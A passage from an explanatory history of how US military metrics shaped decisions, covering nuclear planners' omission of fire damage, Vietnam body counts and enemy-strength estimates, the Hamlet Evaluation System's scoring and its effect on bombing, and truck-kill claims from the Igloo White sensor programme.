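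Weapons testers then deliberately kept fire out of their tests. House No. 1, the subject of well-known photographs, collapsed during a test in Nevada on 17 March 1953. The testers had made it highly fire-resistant beforehand, which was good practice for measuring blast because a burning house would have spoiled the readings. But the tests could improve only the blast tables, and as those tables became more reliable, fire looked more uncertain by comparison.

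The chance to correct this passed when the United States ended atmospheric testing in 1962. Only about a tenth of its more than 1,000 nuclear tests were for studying weapon effects, according to Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015) in *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*. They write that planners gave fire less attention because it was hard to quantify, and so never included it in damage expectancy. Predicting blast damage took less information about a target's contents and the activity there, so the funding went to blast.

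Other people in government were studying fire, so ignorance of it cannot explain the omission. In 1952 analysts at RAND, the Air Force's research contractor, told officials up to President Truman that a five-megaton bomb on a city should produce a firestorm as far as four miles out. A firestorm is a mass fire so intense that it draws in hurricane-force winds from all sides. The Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence*, a catalogue of papers, lists two models of fire spread that contractors presented at a civil defence meeting in California in 1967. It also lists a technical memorandum, *Fire Spread in Urban Areas*, from the Air Force's own Physical Vulnerability Division. Burr writes that the division's analysts knew nuclear explosions could cause mass fires but thought the fires depended on too many imponderables to predict.

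Secrecy made the assumption harder to dispute. In a letter of February 1957, Captain John Morse, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission who had directed nuclear planning for American air operations in Europe, complained that the Pentagon had "rigorously suppressed" one of its own studies and destroyed every copy. The study had questioned planners' neglect of "bonus" effects and concluded that lower-yield weapons could do the job if planners counted everything an explosion did. Nobody can now check how good the study was. Burr thinks it may have been an early version of an Army and Navy critique of Air Force planning, in which case its makers had their own reasons to want fewer bombers.

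The blast measure also reached people who did not know its limits. In March 1957 Gerard Smith, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, set out to improve Secretary of State John Foster Dulles's understanding of nuclear war. Smith described an American attack on the Soviet Union in terms of the overpressure it would produce across the country, and Dulles learned that Russian casualties would run to tens of millions. Burr points out that counting mass fires would have raised the figure.

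### Objections to the 1960 war plan

In 1960 President Eisenhower approved a Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff to combine the services' separate nuclear plans. The head of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile force, also directed the new staff. It produced the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, SIOP-62, which called for a massive strike on military, government and urban-industrial targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Within weeks, three senior officials had objected that the plan's damage calculations counted only blast.

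On 23 November the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, had a letter sent to warn Strategic Air Command that considering only blast might be inflating the number of weapons required, and that the planners had made no effort to account for heat or radiation. Two days later George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist and Eisenhower's science adviser, reported to the president on a visit to the command's headquarters. He said the planners had used blast as their only criterion and had neglected heat, the fires it would cause and radioactive fallout. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, wrote to the Navy's senior officers on 4 December that it was "certain that there will be many firestorms" beyond the area of blast damage.

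Burke had an interest in the outcome, since he saw the new staff as an Air Force attempt to take control of nuclear planning. Kistiakowsky had no service to defend, so his agreement with Burke carries more weight. Both men also objected to how much destruction the plan required. By Burke's account, the damage to facilities in Hiroshima that were left unusable and never repaired would not have met the plan's criteria. Kistiakowsky thought these criteria led to "unnecessary and undesirable overkill". The plan was therefore excessive for at least two reasons, because it ignored fire and because it demanded too much damage, and no public document shows how many weapons each added.

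Eisenhower told an aide that Kistiakowsky's briefing had "frightened the devil out of me", but his administration had only weeks left. Gates raised the matter with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on 20 January 1961, the day Eisenhower left office.

The planning staff responded in a study of damage criteria dated 3 June 1961. The government has blacked out most of the released copy. The staff noted that the spread of fire depends on many conditions. They wrote that firestorms were "not a special characteristic of nuclear explosions" and "may or may not occur". They cited Nagasaki, where in their view no firestorm had followed the bomb.

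The staff had a point about variability. The fire at Hiroshima burned about 4.4 square miles, four times the area burned at Nagasaki, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Researchers usually attribute the difference to terrain, building density and weather. Theodore Postol, an MIT scientist who worked with Eden, counters that a mass fire did occur at Nagasaki. He compares the valley to a fireplace, with its upward slope as the flue.

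The staff's critics had asked about heat and fire, but the staff's reply concerned firestorms. A building can burn down without a firestorm. In Hiroshima, about 63 per cent of all buildings collapsed and burned, another 24 per cent were partially destroyed and burned, and only 5 per cent collapsed without a notable fire. The corresponding figures for Nagasaki were 23, 11 and 3 per cent. Even in Nagasaki, which supposedly showed that fire was unreliable, far more buildings burned than collapsed without a notable fire. These figures cannot show how many of the burned buildings the blast would have ruined anyway, which planners needed to know.

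### Brode's method and its cancellation

Brode, known for his work on blast, took up the question again. By the late 1970s he was working on fire at Pacific-Sierra Research, a contractor, and in the 1980s the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon body responsible for weapon effects, paid for the work. In a 1983 study, Brode and Richard Small argued that a nuclear explosion starts so many fires at once that a large-area fire is sure to develop quickly. Although weather and civil defence measures would change the details, they wrote, planners could predict fire damage "with useful consistency" and about as reliably as blast damage.

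This argument was a direct reply to the 1961 study. An ordinary city fire starts in a few places, so its growth depends on luck, wind and the fire brigade. When thousands of fires start within seconds over several square miles, whether any one of them takes hold matters much less. Brode and colleagues set out to use this reasoning to develop a method that planners could add to the existing vulnerability numbers, so that one system would cover both blast and fire.

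The method won some support inside the government, but its critics kept asking for more work. Officials questioned whether the difference in damage justified the time and cost, and they put off a decision year after year. A 1988 letter to Brode said that fire predictions were still a long way off. In the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled further research.

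Colley told Eden that nobody could predict fire and that planners did not need to, because the attack was "already a very, very devastating attack". "Fire is gravy," he said, and there was no particular need to measure it because "it's just there". Leaving fire out makes sense if the aim is to be sure of destroying a target, since an extra effect can only help, but it is a poor basis for deciding how many weapons to build. If fire is "just there" after every nuclear explosion, it is also regular enough to include in damage calculations.

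Frankel and colleagues take a harsher view of the science. They describe several years of efforts to build a fire-prediction tool for military planning, all "judged failures". They think planners could not rely on such tools to estimate the effect on a particular target, but that the same knowledge may still support a statistically meaningful estimate of how much destruction fire adds in a broad assessment. A planner choosing a weapon for one factory needs to know whether that factory will burn, but an official deciding on the size of an arsenal needs only the average over many targets. Brode's method could therefore have been too uncertain for the planner but good enough for the official. Frankel and colleagues suggest that fuller assessments might support smaller arsenals.

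### The dispute between Eden and Zimmerman

By what Eden calls a "very conservative estimate," mass fires double the damage from modern nuclear weapons. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency put the radius of fire damage at 2 to 5 times that of blast damage. Area grows with the square of the radius, so by those figures fire would damage 4 to 25 times the area that blast does, well above Eden's doubling.

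Her best-known example is a 300-kiloton weapon exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. She calculates that within tens of minutes a mass fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles, a much larger area than the blast would wreck. The yield was realistic, since many American and Russian warheads were at least that powerful.

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at King's College London, attacked Eden's *Whole World on Fire* in a review for *Physics Today* (Zimmerman 2005). He accused Eden and Postol of seeing a government conspiracy where there was only ordinary bureaucratic inertia. He also objected that Eden had chosen a ground-level explosion, which weakens the blast. He wrote that a skilled planner would choose an air burst, because shock waves reflected from the ground extend the blast's reach.

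Zimmerman had calculated several cases and used the wrong printout when writing the review. In the letters pages of Physics Today (2005) he apologised for giving the wrong yields and heights, but argued that the correct figures still understated blast damage. The height that gives comparable blast effects rises with the cube root of the yield. By that rule a 300-kiloton weapon should explode at about 5,000 feet, not 1,500, to match the Hiroshima bomb. Brode defended the lower height because it would put about 140 psi on the Pentagon, which has vital functions several levels underground. He conceded that a higher burst might damage ordinary city buildings over a larger area.

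Burst height changes the gap between how far fire and blast reach, but it does not remove the gap for large weapons. Heat from an explosion spreads over a growing sphere, so at twice the distance each square centimetre receives a quarter as much. In clear air, the distance at which heat reaches a given level therefore grows with the square root of the yield, while the distance for a given blast pressure grows only with the cube root. Haze and absorption by the air offset part of this difference. The National Academies committee calculated distances for both effects at the burst height that maximizes the reach of blast. Its blast threshold was 20 psi, which heavily damages structures, and its heat threshold was 12 calories per square centimetre, a level researchers commonly use for fires in modern cities.

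| Yield (kilotons) | Reach of 20 psi blast (km) | Reach of 12 cal/cm² heat (km) | Heat reach divided by blast reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.76 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 1.30 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 2.23 | 7.9 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.80 | 10.2 | 3.6 |

The table is rough evidence, and it probably overstates fire's reach relative to blast. Ordinary houses collapse at much less than 20 psi, so blast destroys them at greater distances than the second column suggests. Larger weapons also deliver their heat more slowly, so materials need more of it to ignite. Plywood that flames at 9 calories per square centimetre from a 35-kiloton weapon needs 16 from a 1.4-megaton one.

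Zimmerman's own rule of thumb supports Eden on the largest weapons. He wrote that blast dominates from tens of kilotons up to perhaps 100, and that larger weapons are useful mainly for starting fires. If so, a method that counted only blast would have left out the main effect of the 300-kiloton warheads in Eden's example.

Experts disagree about whether blast or fire damaged a larger area of Hiroshima. Zimmerman says the Strategic Bombing Survey's maps show that blast destroyed a far larger area than the mass fire did. Frankel and colleagues reproduce a Defense Department map and say the burned region extended well beyond the region of damaging blast. Both claims can be true only if they refer to different degrees of blast damage.

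Zimmerman's charge that Eden saw a conspiracy is unfounded. Eden (2005), in a letter also titled *Book Review on Fire*, replied that her book argues against explaining the omission by organisational interests, let alone by a plot. Brode thought he had been too involved in the process to have missed a conspiracy, and called her findings "difficult to refute", though arguable. Zimmerman then conceded that "perhaps" he should not have called the book a diatribe or said that she saw a conspiracy, but he still thought the book read as an indictment of the people who calculated damage.

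Interests alone would not predict the omission of fire. An Air Force that wanted more bombers gained from a method that made each bomb look weaker. But Frankel and colleagues note that the nuclear weapons community also has an incentive to count fire, because this makes each weapon more effective on paper. Zimmerman himself wrote that every weapon was precious until the 1970s, so planners had the most to gain from counting each weapon's full effect before then.

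Zimmerman's most substantial defence of the planners is that they could not have included mass fires earlier because no reliable method of calculating them existed until the 1980s. Brode believed they could have done so in 1948, 1954 or 1958. Neither claim is easy to test, since the lack of a method was partly a result of how research had been funded. Brode agreed with Eden that if researchers had put the same effort into fire as into blast, the first targeting plans might have been different. Zimmerman's defence does not apply after the 1980s, and he acknowledged that Eden had shown the targeting agencies failing to change over five decades "even when new and good information was provided".

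### Current practice

The public record does not show exactly how American planners calculate damage today. In 2004 the papers on the decision to cancel Brode's research were still classified, and so was information about the Pentagon's interest in mass fires in the late 1990s, which Burr described as apparently more positive. Some work continued, including an 83-page guide to nuclear fire, listed in the Nautilus catalogue, that Brode wrote in 2000 for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the successor to the Defense Nuclear Agency. Brode also spoke on fire damage at a workshop in Albuquerque in September 2004, where another session covered how the evidence from Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shaped the vulnerability numbers. He later wrote a short paper, subtitled "You Can't Get There from Here", on fire and the workshop.

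Frankel and colleagues made the clearest later statement in 2015, when they wrote that damage expectancy had never included fire. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists fires among the weapon effects that are "not yet well known or difficult to quantify", but it cites Frankel and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation. Planners may have secretly changed their practice since 2015.

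Scientists outside nuclear targeting now study nuclear fires mainly because the smoke might cool the climate. The National Academies committee reviewed their models for its 2025 study but did no quantitative modelling of its own. It listed fire and the resulting emissions among the more uncertain parts of predicting a nuclear war's effects. Daniel (2025), in *Multi-Agency Cooperation Needed to Accurately Model Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a news report on the study, explains that this is partly because fire modellers have concentrated on rural areas and wildland, leaving cities and industrial zones "poorly characterized".

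The committee's findings give some support to both sides of the old argument. It judged that the simple models most researchers use, which assume flat, open ground, probably overpredict how far a weapon's effects reach, especially in cities and hilly country. When researchers simulated a 10-kiloton explosion in San Francisco with the buildings included, shadows greatly reduced the area that received enough heat to start fires. But the simple models also leave out how fires spread, as well as the fires that blast starts by breaking gas lines and electrical equipment. By one estimate, such indirect causes accounted for more than half of the fires at Hiroshima. The blast wave can also blow out flames or leave smouldering rubble that later burns, and the committee could not say which effect matters more.

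The committee recommended that scientists studying the environmental effects of nuclear war develop and validate detailed three-dimensional models of heat, blast, ignition and fire spread. It did not address this advice to the military staffs who choose targets. The Defense and Energy Departments hold more detailed data on weapon effects, and the committee noted that officials can release them through established channels.

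## Body counts, hamlet scores and truck counts in Vietnam

American planners had no real nuclear war against which to test their damage tables, but they could collect data on the war in Vietnam, and officials did so on an unprecedented scale. The United States was defending South Vietnam's noncommunist government against the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency in the south, and the army of communist North Vietnam. Because there was no front line whose movement could show who was winning, officials counted enemy dead, graded villages for security and tallied wrecked trucks. They used these figures to decide where to fight and bomb.

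### McNamara's systems analysts

Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, had worked on statistics for the Army Air Forces during the Second World War and then run the Ford Motor Company. He brought in young analysts from RAND, soon nicknamed the "whiz kids", to apply systems analysis, game theory and computing to the Pentagon's work. *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), the CNA history of measuring progress in war, describes how these methods spread from managing the Pentagon to assessing the war itself. Staff keyed reports from the field into mainframe computers in Saigon and Washington. Many senior officers thought the analysts were dismissing their experience.

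McNamara's taste for numbers was probably not the only reason the military relied on statistics. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press history, argues that the military would probably have cared almost as much about statistics without him, since its briefings were still full of them long after he left.

The figures that staff could collect most easily, such as the number of fortified hamlets built, measured effort and not whether the government was making progress against the insurgents. In 1964 American advisers began judging South Vietnamese patrol boats by how many fishing boats they searched each month. In response, crews spent more time where fishing boats were concentrated and less where they were more likely to find the Viet Cong.

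Officials also pressed for figures that showed progress. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau showed that the war was going badly, using the kind of statistics McNamara trusted. McNamara was furious and asked the secretary of state to make sure the bureau did not do this again. By December he admitted that the bureau's conclusion was right, and he stopped pressing for figures that showed progress. General Paul Harkins, the American commander in Saigon, kept pressing for them until he left in June 1964.

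### The crossover point

The United States never allowed its army to mount a large invasion of North Vietnam or Laos, where the enemy's troops and supplies came from. Commanders therefore put much of their hope in attrition, killing communist soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. Once losses overtook replacements, at what commanders called the "crossover point", the enemy's forces would shrink until their leaders gave up. Guernica's *anything that moves* points out that nobody could tell whether that point was near without counting the dead. Mushen and Schroden call the body count the primary measure of progress from 1966 to 1968.

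The crossover point depends on the difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either can reverse the result. If the communists add 10,000 soldiers a month and the Americans report removing 11,500, the enemy appears to be shrinking by 1,500 a month. But if those reports are 20 per cent too high, the true loss is about 9,600 and the enemy is growing by about 400 a month.

Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon, added to the raw body count. For every 100 enemy dead, its staff assumed that another 28 soldiers had died of wounds elsewhere or been permanently disabled. By 1967 they had raised the 28 to 35. The adjustment was reasonable in principle, since a retreating army carries off its wounded, but it multiplied any mistake in the count.

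The assumptions about the enemy were weaker still. Askonas (2017) argues in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* that the American military badly underestimated how many casualties the communists would accept and how far they could control their losses by declining to fight. An enemy with that control can keep its losses below the number of its recruits, and the crossover point then never arrives, however hard the Americans try.

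Thomas Thayer, one of McNamara's analysts, ran the Southeast Asia division of the Pentagon's Office of Systems Analysis and wrote reports every two months that combined body counts, hamlet ratings and qualitative evidence. In a book published in 1985, long after the war, he complained that the strategy of attrition had made the number of communist troops "a prime measure of success or failure" and so complicated the analysts' work. But he mostly blamed poor data and poor analysis, and still believed that systems analysis could guide a war against insurgents.

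### How the body count grew

Officers reported enemy dead to the superiors who decided their promotions, and MACV pressed them for high counts. Some counted civilians caught in crossfire as enemy soldiers, and some made figures up. Norman Schwarzkopf, who led a battalion in Vietnam and commanded American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, recalled superiors telling him over the radio to invent a number when he did not have one. He said he would answer 250 to get rid of them. MACV's adjustment for 1967 would have turned that 250 into about 338 enemy losses.

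Short tours made the temptation worse. Officers generally held a field command for six or twelve months, too short to win over a district or build up its government. Askonas argues that the body count was the only measure a commander could reliably improve in that time, so officers pursued it at the expense of slower work. Askonas cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

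The number of captured weapons offered a rough check on body counts, because soldiers could not fabricate a captured rifle as easily as an enemy death. During Operation Speedy Express, the Army's 9th Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but found only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. Fighters do carry off weapons, but so wide a gap suggests that many of the dead were unarmed. American officials working to win over the countryside were furious at the damage to years of effort, but the division's commander, Julian Ewell, was promoted.

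An internal Army inquiry in 1970 examined the accusation that the emphasis on body counts had led troops to break the rules protecting civilians, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in it (quoted in Dell and Querubin's 2017 economic study, *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*).

Historians nevertheless doubt that the countrywide total was far off. *The War in Numbers* argues that Americans could not have seen even half of the communist soldiers who died, because so many died under bombing, of disease or in places no patrol reached. These uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the false ones. After the war the Vietnamese government put communist losses at 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing, which is not obviously inconsistent with the American claim of 851,000 killed between 1965 and 1972. Askonas puts the error in the total at no more than 15 or 20 per cent, because artillery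 and bombing produced the largest share of the count and staff assessed those deaths more cautiously.

A body count total that is right only because two errors cancel is of limited use. A commander could not use it to tell which units were winning, and an error of even 15 or 20 per cent could hide whether the enemy was growing or shrinking. An accurate total also does not undo what units did to add to it.

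The body count was one of more than 180 measures that reached the American command, according to Askonas. History News Network's *Judging What's Vital* reports that the Army in Vietnam produced 14,000 pounds of reports a day. It adds that General William Westmoreland, who succeeded Harkins, planned to defend towns and strengthen the South Vietnamese army as well as kill enemy troops. But MACV put more effort into collecting figures than into analysing them, and an officer could find a statistic to support almost any view of the war. Although headquarters had all these measures, a battalion commander could work with only one, and that one had more influence on the fighting.

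### Which enemies to count

To tell whether the enemy was shrinking, MACV also needed to know the enemy's size. Its analysts kept an "order of battle", a list of known enemy units and their strength. In January 1966 they listed 79,600 regular combat troops, which was too low despite their hard work on the figure. They also listed support troops, irregulars (full-time village guerrillas and part-time militias) and "political" personnel, who ran the Communist Party and its administration.

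The last two figures were hardly even guesses. The political figure stayed at 39,175 from January 1966 until October 1967, and the figure for irregulars stayed at 112,760 from May 1966 until October 1967. Together they made up just over half of the total of 295,840 that MACV reported in September 1967. Because analysts copied these two figures from one month to the next, the total could not show attrition.

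By early 1967 MACV's intelligence staff knew that the figures for these categories were too low. In May their chief, Major General Joseph McChristian, was ready to double the figure for the political category and raise those for guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland blocked the change, fearing how the press, Congress and the president would react. That summer the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) argued for higher figures at a series of conferences. Even the lowest defensible estimates came to well over 400,000, while the press had an official figure of 297,000. McChristian's successor told his officers that headquarters "will not accept a figure in excess of the current strength figure". A MACV analyst later published an account of the episode titled "Being Ordered to Lie".

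MACV settled the matter by narrowing its definition of the enemy. The October total left out the militias and political personnel and came to 235,852, almost 60,000 lower than in September, even though analysts had raised the figures for guerrillas and support troops. Westmoreland and his deputy, General Creighton Abrams, proposed the omission because they expected a higher total to bring bad press, although there was also a legitimate argument about whether to count a part-time village militiaman as a soldier. The body count could still include dead militiamen, and subtracting their deaths from a total that excluded them would make the enemy force appear to shrink faster than it did.

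In August the new intelligence chief had also told his officers that the guerrilla figure "must take a steady and significant downward trend", because he was convinced that the enemy was weakening. He was telling his analysts what to conclude, although their count was supposed to test whether he was right.

### One score from 169 questions

Body counts could not show who governed the countryside. In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam began the Hamlet Evaluation System, which rated security and living conditions in each of South Vietnam's hamlets, the small settlements that made up its villages. American district advisers graded each hamlet from A, for firm government control, to E, for a place the Viet Cong dominated at night and largely by day. A separate category, VC, covered hamlets wholly under Viet Cong control.

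Advisers and South Vietnamese officials had reason to grade generously, because their careers went better when their districts appeared to be improving. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions on the ground. The United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system. In the revised system, advisers and their staff answered 169 monthly and quarterly questions about security, politics and the economy, and a computer calculated the grade.

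Dell and Querubin reconstructed the method from classified-era papers and computer tapes. The designers sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, which they called submodels. For each submodel, the computer started with all five grades equally likely and used Bayes's rule to update their probabilities after each answer. It multiplied each grade's probability by the chance of getting that answer from a hamlet of that grade, then rescaled the results to add up to one.

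An invented submodel with two questions shows the arithmetic. The questions are whether armed insurgents entered the hamlet last month (no) and whether the hamlet chief sleeps there at night (yes).

| Grade | Points | Starting probability | Chance of "no" to question 1 | Probability after question 1 | Chance of "yes" to question 2 | Probability after question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.604 |
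| B | 4 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.313 |
| C | 3 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.060 |
| D | 2 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.015 |
| E | 1 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.007 |

The computer then multiplied each grade's points by its probability and added the results. It rounded each submodel's score to the nearest whole number, so 4.4999 became 4 and 4.5001 became 5. The invented hamlet scores 4.49 and would get a 4, or B, even though the calculation gives it a 60 per cent chance of being an A.

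The computer then combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until one remained. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down. For example, a hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.49 on two submodels would have them rounded to 5 and 4, which average 4.5, and would receive a 4. If the computer had averaged first and rounded only at the end, the hamlet would have averaged about 4.6 and received a 5. Military planners saw only the final whole number for each hamlet, and the computer never printed or saved the finer scores.

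The chances in the table, the part of the method that required knowledge of Vietnam, came from officers' opinions. The designers sent field officers a survey that told them they had been chosen "to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor" and asked how likely each answer would be in a hamlet of each grade. Dell and Querubin found the memos on one submodel, for which the officers' estimates had differed widely. The designers discarded any estimate more than two standard deviations from the mean and averaged the rest.

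Those opinions could change a hamlet's grade. If the officers had put the chance of a "no" to the first invented question at 0.6 instead of 0.7 for a B hamlet, the hamlet being graded would score 4.52 and get an A. The method also treats every answer as separate evidence, so a fact that affects two answers, such as a guerrilla raid, would count twice.

The government classified the probabilities, so the people who filled in the forms did not know them. This made the grade harder to rig than when advisers chose it themselves, but an adviser who thought a grade absurd could not find out which assumption had produced it. Averaging also hid the officers' disagreement, which was useful evidence of how little anyone knew.

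Other critics objected to combining hamlet grades at all. Mushen and Schroden describe how the system condensed the grades into one national "pacification" figure for senior officials, which lost the details specific to each place. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Embracing the Fog of War*, a review of a RAND study by Ben Connable, adds that the same change can mean opposite things in two places. More roadside bombs may mean that insurgents are settling in or that they are desperate and about to leave, and better data would not remove that ambiguity.

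### Bombing by rounded score

The Air Force took hamlet grades into account when it planned strikes in South Vietnam. More than half of its attacks there were not based on up-to-the-minute intelligence, and commanders of the military regions planned most of these in advance, to a quota. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions before assigning an aircraft to a target, but the military cut this process back as the number of flights grew. Having a grade ready for every hamlet was convenient for planners who had less time to consider each target.

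It is hard to tell whether the bombing helped by simply comparing bombed hamlets with others. Planners bombed places where the insurgency was already strong, so bombed hamlets would look worse even if the bombs had done some good. Dell and Querubin solved this problem by recalculating the unrounded scores and comparing hamlets just below a rounding threshold with hamlets just above it. A hamlet at 4.49 on a submodel differed little from one at 4.50, but rounding could give them different grades. If the two groups then fared differently, the grade was the likely reason.

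In the next quarter, air or artillery fire struck near homes in a larger share of months in hamlets just below a threshold than in those just above it. The gap was 5.4 percentage points, against an average of 28 per cent. The study attributes this difference mainly to aircraft, because the grade did not immediately affect where ground troops operated. Before the computer assigned the grade, the two groups had similar amounts of bombing and similar numbers of Viet Cong attacks.

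In 1969 the revised system was still being piloted, so the computer calculated the grades but the staff did not distribute them. Falling just below a threshold that year had no effect on later bombing. This is strong evidence that the printed grades caused the extra bombing from 1970 onwards, rather than some hidden weakness in the hamlets that fell just short.

The study then estimated how the bombing affected hamlets between 1970 and the American withdrawal, comparing a hamlet that was not struck with one struck at the average rate, in about a quarter of months.

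| Outcome | Average across the sample | Estimated effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Village has an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad | 38% | up 27 points |
| Viet Cong political organisation is active | 25% | up 25 points |
| Viet Cong attack the hamlet in a given month | 16% | up 9 points |
| Local government collects taxes regularly | 70% | down 25 points |
| All village committee posts are filled | 84% | down 21 points |
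| Hamlet has access to a primary school | 88% | down 16 points |

The guerrilla squads matter most for the argument because their members were local. A rise in their number means that bombing produced new insurgents or made existing ones more active, rather than just moving fighters from place to place. There was little sign that bombing frightened neighbouring villages into obedience. Some American strategists had hoped that it would also drive villagers into the cities, where the government could control them, but the study found no large movement of that kind.

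The sizes of the effects are much less certain than their directions. The range for the guerrilla-squad estimate runs from about 5 points to about 49, and the range for schooling only just excludes no effect. Many of the outcomes also came from the hamlet questionnaires, and advisers might have shaded their answers to justify the bombing or to show that it was working. Other evidence makes this less likely. Army records show more American operations and attacks around the bombed hamlets over time, and in separate interviews, villagers just below the thresholds reported more Viet Cong terrorism and thought less of the police.

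These results describe a feedback loop. A hamlet that just missed a higher grade received more bombs, and its security worsened. The next quarter's questionnaire recorded the decline, the computer gave the hamlet a lower score, and more bombing became more likely. To anyone watching the grades, the system would have seemed to identify troubled hamlets correctly, because the ones it marked down went on to deteriorate.

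Chance largely decided which side of a rounding threshold a borderline hamlet fell on, so rounding accidentally worked like the random patrols that could have broken the invented battalion's loop. Nobody could use this at the time, because the computer discarded the scores that showed which hamlets were borderline. Economists could do so decades later thanks to data tapes that probably survived only because lawyers in a case involving IBM had subpoenaed them. Scholars are still cleaning the war's data, and *Beyond body counts* (2025) presents one of the first systematic attempts to do so for the American files on ground combat.

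The finding covers only the bombing of places that planners knew little about. The grade was one factor among several in choosing targets, along with the aims of commanders in the region, the position of friendly troops and the enemy's movements. Where planners had good intelligence about an important target, they would have bombed it whatever its grade, so the study does not measure what those strikes achieved. The grade contained no evidence about whether bombs would improve conditions, but it described broad conditions fairly well. Large changes in the score were strongly associated with real changes in security, and the chance of being hit in a given month rose from about 5 per cent for the weakest A hamlets to nearly 75 per cent for the strongest E hamlets.

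Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between two military regions. The US Marines ran the northern region, where they stationed small units in villages and built schools and markets. The Army ran the southern region and relied on heavy firepower. Hamlets on the Marines' side suffered fewer attacks, and their residents thought better of the Americans and of their own government. The Army favoured the body count and the amount of ammunition fired as measures, while the Marines tracked their work in the villages. Other differences between the services may have contributed, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one based on rounding.

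### Counting trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through the jungle of neighbouring Laos. By 1966 McNamara had lost faith that bombing North Vietnam could stop the traffic. He asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists who advised the government, to study an alternative. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Igloo White* (2004), they found that the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the south. They proposed a barrier of mines and electronic sensors. Almost every senior commander in the Pacific opposed it, but McNamara went ahead. Only the part that the Air Force ran in Laos, code-named Igloo White, lasted.

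The system, which began work in late 1967 according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*, consisted of sensors, relay aircraft and a computer center. Aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors along the trail. Some hung in the trees and picked up the sound of engines and voices, while others stuck in the ground and detected vibration. Crews dropped them in strings of five or six so that at least three would survive the fall, and had to replace them every few weeks when the batteries ran down. Aircraft circled overhead day and night to relay the sensors' weak signals to a base in Thailand, where two of the most powerful computers of the time matched each signal to a place on an electronic map of the trail. Analysts worked out a convoy's speed and direction from the order in which the sensors responded, and strike aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes.

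*IGLOO WHITE (Initial Phase)*, an Air Force account of the programme's early period, calls it exceedingly costly and complex. Its sensors did have real successes. When North Vietnamese troops besieged the Marine base at Khe Sanh in early 1968, the military tracked them with sensors meant for the barrier, and even the Marines, who had disliked the idea, said the sensors worked. On the trail, analysts had to distinguish trucks from wind, thunder and frogs. The North Vietnamese drove animals past the sensors and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool the ones that detected human scent. Some routes had no sensors, and the North Vietnamese kept building a mile or two of new road a day.

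It was much easier to detect a convoy than to tell what a strike had done to it. The sensors showed which stretch of road trucks were on but not where each truck was, so pilots scattered bombs over an area, usually at night and often through cloud. According to CHECO (2020), the online copy of a report by the Air Force's wartime history project, weather completely hid the results of nearly 40 per cent of sensor-based strikes on moving trucks between July 1970 and March 1971. From October to April, crews reported that 2,586 such strikes had destroyed 338 trucks and set off 1,460 secondary explosions and fires. Air Force analysts thought these reports understated the damage, but they had no better data.

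The Air Force's total claims for the trail were far higher because they covered every kind of aircraft, including the AC-130 gunships that found most of their own targets. The published figures do not show how many of the trucks were found with the help of sensors. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, did not believe the claims and arbitrarily discounted them by 75 per cent. Staff of a Senate subcommittee reported in 1971 that most American officials discounted them by about 30 per cent. The table applies both rates to the Air Force's totals for each dry season, when the traffic was heaviest.

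| Dry season | Trucks destroyed or damaged, Air Force claim | After a 30% discount | After a 75% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

A flat discount isn't based on new evidence and doesn't change the trend. Every column more than triples in two years, so an official who accepted the lowest figures would still have concluded that the campaign was improving quickly. Senate staff had a better objection, based on an independent estimate. The claim for the latest year exceeded the number of trucks that the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam, though the embassy may have been wrong.

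The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that the number of trucks North Vietnam imported from its allies roughly matched the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. He thought this did not prove the claims but meant that nobody could dismiss them out of hand. The Air & Space Forces Association, which is sympathetic to the Air Force, judges that aircrews tended to overstate the number of trucks they destroyed and that intelligence agencies tended to discount their claims too heavily.

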